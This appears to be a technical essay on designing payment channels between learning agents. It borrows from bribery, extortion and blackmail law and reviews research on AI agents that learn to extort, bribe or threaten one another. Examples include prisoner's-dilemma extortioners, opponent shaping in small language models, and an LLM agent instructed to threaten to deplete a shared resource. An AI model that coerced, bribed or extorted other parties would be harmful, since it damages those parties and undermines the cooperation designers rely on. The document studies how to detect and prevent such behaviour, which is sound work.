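| One agent unlocks C's gate and another distracts the dog; theft requires both | 0 | 5 | 5 |
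| Two agents each open a different gate; theft requires only one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The developer's promises to three neighbours | 0 | 0 | 5 for each neighbour |

Only the third test works in every row. But if it removes all of A's payments at once, it can miss a harm that A offsets with a benefit. If A also pays for cleaning that is worth 6 to C, C ends up 1 better off despite the theft. The designer therefore has to test A's payments separately and together, and test groups of payers, since several payers could split the cost of one harmful plan.

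### Testing the incentive function

Querying the incentive function works for both threats and unpaid promises. To check the developer's offer, the designer would need to ask what each neighbour receives if exactly two vote yes. In a larger environment, the designer may not know which situations to try.

A designer could adapt the method Tran and Yu (2026) use in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare how its rival responds in the two versions. Both versions use the same random seeds, so later differences come from the forced cut.

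Tran and Yu used this method on small language models they had trained to set prices. Some had trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When paired with copies of themselves, agents from both groups could earn 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. After a forced price cut of 10%, agents from the first group did not react. In four of nine training runs, agents from the second group matched the cut and made it unprofitable. Profits alone could not have shown which agents would penalise a rival for undercutting.

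A designer could look for payments for harm by making two copies of the orchard, forcing B to guard the gate in one and leave it in the other. If A's incentive function pays 2 only when B leaves, and C loses 5 only then, the designer has found such a payment. Tran and Yu also check that their audit detects agents instructed to punish, and they use agents that cannot collude to show outcomes without any strategy. In the orchard, the equivalents would be an incentive function built to pay for harm and one trained without C present.

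To catch proxies and split payments, the designer needs a broader search. The designer could freeze A's incentive function and train new recipients to maximise only what A pays them. These recipients would seek out whatever A rewards most, including combinations of actions that the designer had not thought to query. If C's return then falls, the designer can examine why. This test would produce some false alarms, because real recipients also pursue their own tasks and might never take the harmful actions.

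### Ordinary competition

The rule as stated is too broad. In the last row of the first table of verdicts, A hires B to help pick apples in a shared orchard, and C's return falls from 5 to 3 because fewer apples remain. C has lost out to competition, but nobody has taken anything that belonged to it. Where agents compete for the same resources, almost any useful payment will reduce another agent's return, so a strict ban could eliminate much of the cooperation that the channel was meant to produce.

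Forbidding only payments that lower the total return would not solve this. In the second-price auction, the bidders gain exactly what the seller loses, so such a rule would allow their deal. It would also allow theft whenever the apples are worth as much to the thief as to the owner.

A better remedy is to use a moral baseline, which reflects what the third party is entitled to. The seller could be entitled to bids made without payments between bidders, and C to the apples it has already picked but not to those still on the trees. C's baseline in the shared orchard would then be its return when B picks for itself, perhaps also 3, and A could hire B. Exclusive contracts can also lower prices for consumers and raise total welfare, under conditions that Gratz and Reisinger (2011) describe in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*. A ban that counted only the excluded rival's loss would forbid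 those contracts too.

### A ban or compensation

A designer could make the payer compensate whoever loses instead of forbidding harmful payments. A would then owe C 5 for the apples on top of the 2 it pays B, so stealing apples worth 5 would no longer be profitable. The developer would owe the neighbours 15 and would go ahead only if the project were worth more than that. If it were worth 20, compensation would allow a gain of 5 that a ban would prevent.

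Compensation requires a more accurate estimate of the harm than a ban does. In the second-price auction, bidder 1 gains 7.9 from the deal and the seller loses 8, so full compensation makes the deal unprofitable by only 0.1. If the designer underestimates the loss by 10%, bidder 1 owes only 7.2 and keeps 0.7. A ban with a margin of 0.5 would stop the deal under either estimate. Third parties might also expose themselves to harm to collect compensation, for example by leaving apples where other agents are likely to trample them. A payer with no money could not compensate anyone.

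Agents also have to be able to see the payer's deals with others. Segal shows that when each agent sees only its own offer, the payer cannot commit to compensating agents for the effects of those other deals. Once one agent has signed, the payer and the next agent can both gain from a deal that harms the first.

Compensation therefore suits losses that a designer can measure and a payer can afford, such as trampled apples. A ban is safer when the payer's gain is close to the victim's loss, as in the auction, because slightly underestimating the loss would make the harm profitable again.

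## What bribery and extortion law suggests

A ban on harmful payments doesn't settle which agent to penalise when a payment breaks it. Suppose agent A pays agent B 2 to open a gate with apples worth 5 behind it. If the apples belong to C and B's job is to guard them, A has bribed B. If the apples belong to A and B won't open the gate without payment, B has extorted 2 from A. The payment log is the same in both cases, but A is an accomplice in the first and a victim in the second. Criminal law has long had to distinguish such cases, and some of its rules carry over to payments between learning agents.

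### What each offence forbids

Under the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, a person commits bribery by corruptly giving, offering or promising anything of value to a federal official to influence an official act. An official commits it by corruptly demanding or accepting something of value in return for being influenced. An offer counts even if the official turns it down, and the benefit can go to someone other than the official. A separate provision, with a much lighter penalty, covers gratuities, which a person gives "for or because of" an official act.

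The U.S. Code's *Interference with commerce by threats or violence*, known as the Hobbs Act, defines extortion as obtaining property from someone "with his consent" through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear, or by using a public office. The fear can be of economic harm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2402 Hobbs Act Generally*. Consent separates extortion from robbery, which is taking property against the victim's will.

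The UK's *Bribery Act 2010* also covers private business. It forbids paying someone to perform a task improperly, which means breaking an expectation of good faith or impartiality, or an expectation that comes with a position of trust. The standard is what a reasonable person in the UK would expect. For activities outside UK law, local custom counts only if written local law permits or requires it.

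Another American law, the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, applies to foreign officials who demand or accept bribes in connection with business. Congress passed it in December 2023, then repealed and re-enacted it in July 2024 through the *Foreign Extortion Prevention Technical Corrections Act*. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, does not cover those who pay the bribes, because an older law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, applies to them.

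| Offence | Who commits it | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery of a US federal official | Payer and official | 15 years |
| Illegal gratuity to a US federal official | Payer and official | 2 years |
| Extortion under the Hobbs Act | Whoever obtains the property | 20 years |
| Bribery under the UK Act | Payer and recipient | 10 years |
| Demanding or accepting a bribe as a foreign official | Official | 15 years |

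Two of these details apply directly to a peer-incentive channel. An unaccepted offer already counts as bribery, so a designer should apply the rules to what an incentive function would pay, not only to what it has paid. The UK Act's treatment of custom is a reason not to judge agents by their recent behaviour. A is still entitled to its apples even if B has charged it at the gate every day for a year and the charge has become customary.

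### Whom to penalise

An official can commit extortion without making any demand. In *Evans v. United States* (1992), a county commissioner in Georgia had taken $7,000 in cash from an FBI agent posing as a property developer who wanted land rezoned. The agent had started nearly all their conversations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the commissioner's conviction for extortion, holding that an official commits this offence by taking a payment that is not due, knowing that it is in return for official acts. Many lower courts had reasoned that the office itself supplies the coercion.

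This form of extortion is roughly the same as taking a bribe, so the two offences overlap. The Court accepted that they may be mutually exclusive when someone pays out of fear, because a frightened victim doesn't pay voluntarily.

An agent that controls a gate is in a position similar to an official's. Other agents may learn to pay it without any visible demand, because the gate stays shut when they don't. A designer therefore has to examine how the gatekeeper treats agents that pay nothing.

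The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ocasio v. United States* (2016) concerns the payer's guilt. Police officers in Baltimore sent drivers with damaged cars to a particular repair shop, whose owners paid them $150 to $300 for each car. As many as 60 officers took part, and by early 2011 the scheme brought in at least 90% of the shop's customers. One officer argued that he could not have conspired with the owners to extort money from the owners themselves. The Court disagreed because the owners shared the officers' plan.

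The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted payers who join a conspiracy with a restaurant owner who reluctantly pays a health inspector to avoid being shut down, who consents to the payment but does not conspire. A dissenting opinion objected that in extortion the official is the only perpetrator and the payer is always a victim.

A designer can't tell whether a learning agent paid reluctantly, but can compare the agent's returns with what it is entitled to. The table makes this comparison for three payments of 2 from A to B.

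| What A pays for | A's entitlement | A's return without paying | A's return after paying | Whom to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B opens the gate to C's apples | 0 | 0 | 3 | A and B |
| B opens the gate to A's own apples, and would otherwise keep it shut | 5 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Nothing, since B would have opened the gate to A's apples anyway | 5 | 5 | 3 | Neither |

A is a victim if refusing to pay leaves it below its entitlement. It is an accomplice if the payment lifts it above its entitlement at C's expense. The gain has to come at C's expense because a fair payment for pulling the lever in Escape Room also leaves the payer better off than before.

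An agent can be both victim and accomplice. Suppose B charges 2 to open a gate that leads to A's apples and C's apples, each set worth 5. A gets 0 by refusing and 8 by paying and taking both sets. The designer should make A give up C's apples and penalise B both for the charge and for its part in the theft.

The comparison needs a moral baseline, because a baseline predicted from runs in which B keeps the gate shut would make A seem to gain by paying for its own apples.

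### Rewards paid afterwards

American law treats a reward differently if nobody agreed on it before the official acted. In 2013, the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year, the dealer gave the mayor, James Snyder, a cheque for $13,000. Prosecutors said it was a reward for the contracts, while Snyder said it was for consulting work.

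In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a decision upholding a mayor's conviction. It held that the federal law on bribing state and local officials covers payments agreed on before the official act, but not gratuities for past acts. A payment made after the act is still a bribe if the official agreed to it beforehand.

One of the Court's reasons was fair notice. If the law covered gratuities, 19 million state and local officials would have to guess which thank-you gifts could send them to prison for up to ten years. States and cities can set their own limits. Colorado, for example, allows gifts under $75, and Kansas allows gifts under $40 a year.

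The UK Act, by contrast, forbids rewarding someone for performing a task improperly. Its wording doesn't require any agreement beforehand, so the test is whether the recipient acted improperly.

The British approach suits learning agents better. LIO agents reward each other only after the recipient has acted, and without any prior agreement. But each reward makes the recipient more likely to repeat the act, so it works like a promise of a reward in the next episode. Banning all rewards given after the act would rule out every LIO reward, while exempting those without a prior agreement would permit every bribe. A designer should instead forbid rewards for harmful acts, regardless of when the reward arrives. A reward resembles a true gratuity only if it arrives after the recipient has stopped learning, because it then can't change what the recipient does.

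A stricter rule makes sense for agents whose role resembles an official's, such as an escrow holder that decides whether a recipient has earned its money. Suppose A always tips the escrow holder 1 after a decision in its favour, and B never tips. The escrow holder will learn to favour A, even if all its decisions so far have been correct. Barring such agents from accepting anything from the parties they judge prevents little cooperation, because the designer can fund their work separately.

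If the designer exempts small gifts, the Kansas rule is the better model, since it limits the total over a period. An exemption for any single payment below 0.02 would let an agent pay 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps, or 10 in all.

### Protecting agents that report

When the law punishes both the giver and the taker of a bribe, neither has much reason to report it. Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed a remedy in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe Should Be Treated as Legal* (2011). It covers "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a permit or a tax refund. The giver would go free and get the money back, while the official's penalty would double, leaving the total punishment unchanged.

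The proposal relies on the payer no longer needing the official once it has what it paid for. Suppose A has paid 2 to B for access to A's own apples, and a report always leads to a refund and a penalty. The table shows the effect of each rule.

| | Both penalised 3 | Only B penalised 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What A gains by reporting | −1 | 2 |
| Does A report? | No | Yes |
| What B gains by demanding 2 | 2 | −6 |
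| Does B demand payment? | Yes | No |

*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) found in a laboratory game that exempting bribe payers from punishment could substantially reduce corruption. The effect was weaker when payers had little to gain by reporting, or when officials could retaliate.

Both problems can arise in a channel. Without the refund, A gains nothing from a report and may never learn to make one. And if B can respond by keeping the gate shut next season, A recovers 2 now but loses 5 later. A designer who exempts payers therefore also has to protect them, for example by taking control of the gate away from B after a report. Hiding the reporter's identity would be less reliable, because a gatekeeper with few customers can guess who complained.

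Critics in India objected that legalising such payments would make bribery seem acceptable and expose honest officials to false complaints. The first objection has no obvious equivalent among learning agents, but the second does. A could pay an honest gatekeeper, B, without being asked and then report B. A gains nothing from this if the refund equals the payment, but gains 1 each time if the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each report. The designer should therefore check whether the gate would have stayed shut without the payment before penalising B.

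India chose a narrower exemption when it amended its anti-corruption law in 2018. A person who pays a bribe is guilty unless someone compelled the payment and the payer reports it within seven days. A similar rule for agents would exempt a payer only if refusing would have left it with less than it was entitled to and it reports the payment promptly.

American law on foreign bribery long had the opposite asymmetry. Transparency International U.S.'s *FEPA Factsheet* (2023) criticised it for punishing companies that paid but not the officials who demanded the money. The factsheet cites an OECD survey in which officials' home governments punished them in only about 20% of cases. The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act now covers the officials but does not exempt the payers, so a company that has already paid may incriminate itself by reporting the demand.

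None of these exemptions would uncover the bribe that lets A take C's apples. A gains 3 from the bribe and B gains 2, so a refund gives A no reason to report it. The designer has to detect the bribe by its effect on C.

### How stopping bribes can encourage extortion

A designer might appoint an agent to inspect others and pay it for each breach it reports. A large enough reward stops the inspector from taking bribes to stay silent, but also gives it a reason to invent breaches. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun analyse this trade-off in *Bribery versus Extortion* (2010). They conclude that it can be best to tolerate some bribery, but never extortion, because a bribe still costs money to an agent that broke the rule, while extortion takes money from one that obeyed it.

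For example, suppose A has to clean, which costs it 1, and pays a fine of 3 if B reports that it hasn't. B can fabricate a report, which costs B 1. Whenever A and B can both gain from a private deal, they split the gain equally.

| | B earns 1 for each breach it reports | B earns 3 for each breach it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't clean | A bribes B with 2 | B reports A, which pays the fine of 3 |
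| A cleans | B leaves A alone | B threatens a false report and extorts 2.5 |
| A's total cost if it doesn't clean | 2 | 3 |
| A's total cost if it cleans | 1 | 3.5 |
| A's better choice | Clean | Don't clean |

With the smaller reward, B would gain nothing by fabricating a report, so it has no reason to carry out a threat. A could skip the cleaning and bribe B, but cleaning is cheaper. With the larger reward, A would have to pay at least 3 to keep B quiet, which is no better than the fine, so bribery stops. But a false report now earns B 2 after its costs, so the threat is credible and A does better by not cleaning, which defeats the purpose of the inspection.

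The trade-off disappears if reports are hard enough to fake. If B lost more than 3 by making a false report, the larger reward would stop bribery without encouraging extortion. A designer with a simulator can often achieve this by checking each report against a recording of what happened.

Tolerating bribery is also less safe if B's learned policy commits it to its threats, because B could then extort A under either reward.

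The American bribery statute suggests another way to pay inspectors. It forbids payments that influence a witness's testimony, but lets a party cover a witness's reasonable travel costs and lost time. A designer could likewise pay B a flat fee for inspecting, whatever it reports. In the example, B would then have no reason to invent a breach. A could skip the cleaning and buy B's silence for 1.5, but cleaning would cost it only 1. If cleaning cost 2, however, A would prefer to pay the bribe, so a flat fee is enough only when following the rule costs less than the bribe.

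### Payments for silence

Suppose A sees B take C's apples and demands a payment of 2 from B to keep quiet. A is free to tell C, and in other circumstances it could ask B for 2. But if a person demanded money for silence in this way, most legal systems would treat it as the crime of blackmail. Legal scholars have long puzzled over why combining two lawful acts can be a crime.

James Lindgren argues in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984) that the blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. C has an interest in getting the apples back, and A sells that interest for its own profit. Nozick's explanation, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is that a person who buys a blackmailer's silence gets only what they would have had if the blackmailer did not exist or had left them alone.

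Comparing B's returns with a baseline doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out C's loss. Suppose B has stolen 5 apples from C, who would recover them all if it learned of the theft, and A proposes to stay silent in exchange for 2. B ends with 3 apples by paying and 0 by refusing. If A would otherwise have told C, B would have ended with 0, so the proposal is an offer. If A would otherwise have ignored the theft, B would have kept all 5, so the same proposal is a threat. In both cases, C loses 5 apples if B pays.

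The simplest rule for a channel is to forbid payments for hiding a breach from its victim or from the designer, whichever agent proposes the payment. This would prevent little useful cooperation. The rule should cover only breaches, because agents may have good reasons to pay for other kinds of privacy, such as keeping a bid secret before an auction closes. A designer can enforce the rule by querying B's incentive function twice for the same theft, once with A reporting it and once with A silent, and checking whether the payment changes.

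### Where the analogy fails

The word "corruptly" in the American statutes refers to a state of mind, and a trained incentive function has no state of mind that a court could recognise. The designer therefore has to ask whether the payment depends on the harmful act. Rules that don't require guilty knowledge are easier to apply to learning agents. Under the UK Act, for instance, a person who accepts a reward for improper work can be guilty without knowing that the work was improper.

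To establish duties and entitlements, courts can draw on job descriptions, property law and public expectations, but agents have only the duties and property that a designer assigns. In the gate example, the designer's choice of owner for the apples decided whether A was a briber or a victim. If the designer assigns no owner, the legal categories don't determine which A is.

Legal penalties also work largely by deterring people who have never received one. This deterrence depends on how likely people think enforcement is, which can change quickly. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to start no new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days. According to the Pub K Group's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the department's June 2025 guidelines told prosecutors to focus on strong signs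 of corrupt intent and not to penalise routine business practices abroad.

Prosecutions then resumed. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) counts two company settlements, one company indictment and two trial victories in the second half of 2025. Arnold & Porter reported that by summer 2026 the Justice Department was still enforcing the law but also trying to drop some older cases, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission had brought no new cases that year. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta in a bribery case involving more than $375,000. The Justice Department called it the first prosecution under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to EconoTimes' *Former Honduran Consul General Charged in Bribery Scheme Over $375,000*.

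A learning agent cannot read about a bribery or extortion case and change its behaviour. Suppose each forbidden payment earns an agent 2, and the designer catches one in 100 and fines the agent 300. The average fine is 3 per payment, so a person who knew the odds would stop. But the agent has a 37% chance of making its first 100 payments without a fine, and by then it may have formed a strong habit. Fining the agent 3 for every forbidden payment takes the same amount on average and teaches it much faster. No fine will change what the agent does once it has stopped learning.

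If a designer can detect every forbidden payment as it happens, the program can block it, so there is little reason to fine anyone. Penalties are more useful when the harm appears only later, or when agents have different owners. The UK Bribery Act suggests whom to penalise in the second case. A business commits an offence if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it an advantage, unless the business can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar rule would hold owners responsible for an agent's bribes unless they had properly tested the agent's incentive function. Unlike the agent, the owner can understand the penalty in advance and retrain the agent to avoid it.

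## Checking whether coercion moves to ordinary actions

An agent that cannot fine another may still be able to hurt it by blocking a path, attacking, taking more than its share of a common resource or withholding help. Channel substitution occurs when coercion moves from a restricted incentive channel to ordinary actions like these. Similarly, a larger reward for inspectors can replace bribery with extortion.

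### When an ordinary action can replace a fine

Suppose agent A wants agent B to clean the river, which costs B 1 and gives A and eight others 0.3 each. A designer has banned fines, but A can still trample B's trees, which would cost B 3. Let $c$ be what B loses by complying, $h$ the harm that A threatens, and $q$ the probability that A carries out the threat if B refuses. B does better to comply if

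$$qh > c.$$

Trampling therefore works if A does it after more than a third of refusals. Briefly standing in B's way, which reduces B's reward by 0.5, would not work even if A did it after every refusal.

The threat must also benefit A. If B still refuses by accident 7% of the time, A gains 0.3 in 93% of rounds and tramples in the rest, so A benefits on average unless it loses more than about 4 each time it tramples. A must also be committed to trampling, which it is if its trained policy stays fixed while B learns.

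Trampling can do more damage than the fine it replaces. A fine of 1.1 would have been enough to get B to clean. If B refuses 100 times before it learns to obey, it loses 110 under fines and 300 under trampling.

Withholding help gives an agent power only if the others cannot replace that help. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots in Escape Room and made one of them do nothing. With four robots and a lever that took two to operate, the other three usually escaped without the idle robot's help. If the lever takes three, an idle robot can trap everyone, because the other three must all stay at the lever. A designer can weaken this kind of threat by providing a spare helper.

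Ordinary learners do not easily discover threats of this kind because the benefit comes only after many learning updates. They do not reliably learn when to reward others for the same reason. Coercion is more likely to move to ordinary actions if A's training takes account of how B learns, or if B adapts so quickly that A benefits within the same episode.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

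A player can extort another without a payment channel by choosing when to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved this for a game in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the strategy below, the extortioner, X, bases each move only on the previous round with the other player, Y.

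| Previous round | Payoffs (X, Y) | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Y defected | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only X defected | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever Y does, the players' long-run average scores satisfy

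$$s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1).$$

X therefore gains three times as much as Y, relative to what each would get if both always defected. In general, $s_X - P = \chi(s_Y - P)$, where $P$ is the payoff from mutual defection and $\chi$ is the extortion factor.

Press and Dyson prove the relation above using determinants, but there is a shorter proof using the table. Over a long game, X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes in the fourth column must average zero. Each change is 1/26 of the number in the last column, so the last column must average zero too, which is the relation.

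Y does best by always cooperating. X then defects in four rounds out of eleven, and X averages 3.73 while Y averages 1.91. If Y always defects, it gets only 1. Press and Dyson also simulated a Y that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its score. With an extortion factor of 5, X reached its highest possible score, 3.94, in all ten runs, and Y ended with 1.59.

Whether this is a threat in the sense used for fines depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 1 that each of two selfish learners would get, X is making a very lopsided offer, because Y still gets 1 by refusing. X is making a threat if Y is entitled to the 3 from mutual cooperation.

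Y can hold out for better terms if it believes X might change its strategy. But if X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, resisting only costs Y money. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that fit this account. People played against computer programs, and extortionate programs outperformed generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

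Commitment can also protect the target. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies that lower an extortioner's score as its demands rise, so the extortioner does best by settling for an equal split. One of these strategies repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. But if both players are fixed extortioners, both end up defecting.

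Chen and Fu also found that extortion can backfire if a lone defector and its victim have a lower combined payoff than two players who both defect. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, where a lone defector and its victim get a total of −3 and two defectors get −4.

### Learners that put pressure on each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models that could influence each other only through their moves. One model learned after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, learned only after five episodes, so its training could reward moves that changed its opponent's later behaviour.

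| Game | Two ordinary learners, average each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent kept cooperating although it could have secured a payoff of 1 by defecting. Because the opponent would have done better by refusing, this is closer to Chelărescu's unpaid lever-puller than to a working threat. In Stag Hunt, the same training method helped both players because the shaper led its opponent out of the worse equilibrium. The shaping results come from five runs per game with one small model, Gemma 2 2B.

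The shaper needed a special training schedule to see how its moves affected another learner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed that need by using agents that adapt during an episode. Each agent's policy takes in the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, so the agent can work out how its partner plays and respond without changing its parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then reinforce an agent's pressure on its partner, because the agent benefits before the episode ends.

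Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each one and find a good response within the episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the reward by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating within an episode, and learning across episodes then strengthened the cooperation.

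Fixed extortioners cannot reach this result, because the strategy in the table above never cooperates after mutual defection. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained could change their behaviour when their partner pressured them.

In the full experiment, agents played half their episodes against each other and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate under both learning algorithms tested. When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start which kind they faced, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The results cover ten random seeds.

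Some pressure through ordinary actions may therefore support cooperation, and a designer who removes all of it could lose that cooperation. The evidence for this is indirect, because the two changes that led to defection removed the agents' reason to adapt to unknown partners but left them able to hurt each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents hurt each other by defecting, so a designer could not disable the harmful act without removing the dilemma.

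The cooperation also depended on both agents being able to push back. The frozen agent could not learn from its losses across episodes, and its partner kept the larger share. A designer may do better to prevent one-sided pressure than to remove every means of retaliation.

### Threats by language models

Unequal power can ruin a shared resource even if nobody makes a threat. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four language-model agents take money from a pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. With equal power, all four chose at once and could take up to $30 each. In a second version, a "boss" with the same limit chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also chose last but could take everything.

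With GPT-5, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run with equal agents or a boss, but in no run with a king. The group's total payoff was 942 with the boss and 185 with the king, so limiting one harmful action made a large difference for this model. The limit was not enough for GPT-4o-mini, whose pool never lasted the full game even with a boss. Borah varied the agents' power rather than whether they made threats, so greed alone could explain the losses.

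In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested an explicit threat by instructing one of four agents to take 25 units every month and to deplete the whole resource if anyone objected. A score combining survival, earnings, equality and restraint fell from 100% to 20% in a fishing game. It fell by 85% in a sheep-grazing game and by 84% in a pollution game.

Those figures overstate the effect of the threat alone. In the fishing game, cooperative agents built on the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 10 units a month, so an agent taking 25 would have strained the resource without saying anything. Agents told only to be greedy caused an even faster collapse. Isolating the threat's effect would require a control agent that silently takes 25 units. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also wrote the threat into the agent's instructions, so the experiment does not show whether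 an agent would turn to threats after losing access to fines.

Threats can also prevent the agreement they are meant to secure. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two agents arrange a meeting and told one of them to use coercion. That agent often got its preferred time, but many negotiations ended with no meeting.

### Giving the target a surrogate goal

A designer who cannot disable every harmful action may be able to make threats less destructive by giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that leads it to treat a harmless act as if it were harmful. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up a market. Bob can make the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance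 of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested this with 101 scenarios. In one, a company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the money that spreading them would cost. A successful method makes a model give in to the second threat as often as it originally gave in to the first.

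The researchers compared a simple instruction, fine-tuning (further training on examples), and a three-step procedure that detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond to the translation. Each step uses a separate prompt, so the model making the decision never sees that the original threat was harmless. A fourth method added fine-tuning to the translation step. Fine-tuning the whole response matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple instruction did much worse.

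A surrogate goal should not change how the agent behaves when nobody is making a threat. To test this, the researchers added 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as an art installation. By their rough conversion, the three-step procedure changed the probability of preventing the fire by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The three-step procedure is therefore the better choice overall, although GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 threat scenarios were usable for that model. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing.

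The defence also has limits that better models would not remove. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about the burnt money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well. Bob could make the agent less willing to give in to the original threat, but he would then bear the harm if Alice ignored the harmless one.

In the orchard, a designer could lower B's learning reward by 3 whenever B refuses to clean and A responds by discarding as much of its own reward as it would lose by trampling. A could then train B to clean without destroying any apples. This surrogate goal would reduce the damage from failed threats, but it would not reduce the coercion, because B would still clean unpaid.

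### A test with four conditions

A designer can test whether a ban on fines merely moves coercion to other actions by training the same agents with fines allowed or banned, and with harmful actions available or disabled. The table shows the expected results in the river example if A replaces fines with trampling. It leaves out accidental refusals and assumes nobody would clean without pressure.

| Fines | Trampling | What A does if B refuses | B's loss | Group's gain |
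|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Available | Fines B | 1 | 1.7 |
| Allowed | Disabled | Fines B | 1 | 1.7 |
| Banned | Available | Tramples B's trees | 1 | 1.7 |
| Banned | Disabled | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The designer measures B's loss against a fifth set of runs, with no channel and no trampling.

Let $L$ be B's average loss in each condition. The designer can measure how much less the ban protects B when trampling is possible:

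$$S = (L_{\text{banned, available}} - L_{\text{allowed, available}}) - (L_{\text{banned, disabled}} - L_{\text{allowed, disabled}}).$$

In the table, $S = (1-1)-(0-1) = 1$. If the ban protected B equally well in both environments, $S$ would be 0.

A positive $S$ alone does not establish substitution, because A might have relied on trampling even while it could fine B. The designer also has to test A against a scripted partner that refuses. Coercion has moved if A responds by fining the partner when fines are allowed and by trampling when they are not.

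Removing both threats frees B from unpaid work but keeps the river dirty, which leaves the group 1.7 worse off, as the last column shows. The designer could then look for a way to pay for the cleaning, such as the contract that charges each of the nine beneficiaries 0.15.

The designer should record the following at several points in training, since successful threats leave few traces by the end:

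- Each agent's return, as well as the total.
- How often each agent harms another after a refusal and after compliance. An agent that tramples trees equally often in both cases may just be taking a short cut.
- What the harmful act costs the agent that does it, and whether that agent gains anything from it directly.
- In repeated games, how often each agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense requires an exact relation between these rates, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains, so a learned policy may only come close.
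- Threats in any messages. The coding rules in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) count a message only if it uses a negative consequence to press the other agent to comply. They exclude firm preferences, ordinary refusals and neutral warnings about the rules.

When disabling a harmful action, the designer should leave it on the agents' list of choices but remove its effect. Otherwise the agents would have fewer actions to explore, which could change how well they learn to cooperate. Some harmful acts will remain, because an agent that can move can usually get in another's way. If B still loses reward in the fourth condition, the designer should look for one of these remaining acts.

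No published study appears to have run all four conditions. Nikkhoo and colleagues came closest, manipulating incentives and ordinary actions separately in Escape Room and the prisoner's dilemma. In one experiment, a robot sent the others a constant payment so large that it drowned out every other reward. The others stopped learning from their actions, and the group completed its task far less often. In another, a robot chose actions that minimised its own reward. Nikkhoo and colleagues did not restrict the channel to see whether a robot would switch from one method to the other.

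The test needs more runs than a simple comparison because $S$ combines the random variation of four averages. If B's loss has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, 20 runs per condition give each average a standard error of 0.22 and $S$ a standard error of 0.45. The effect of 1 in the river example would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

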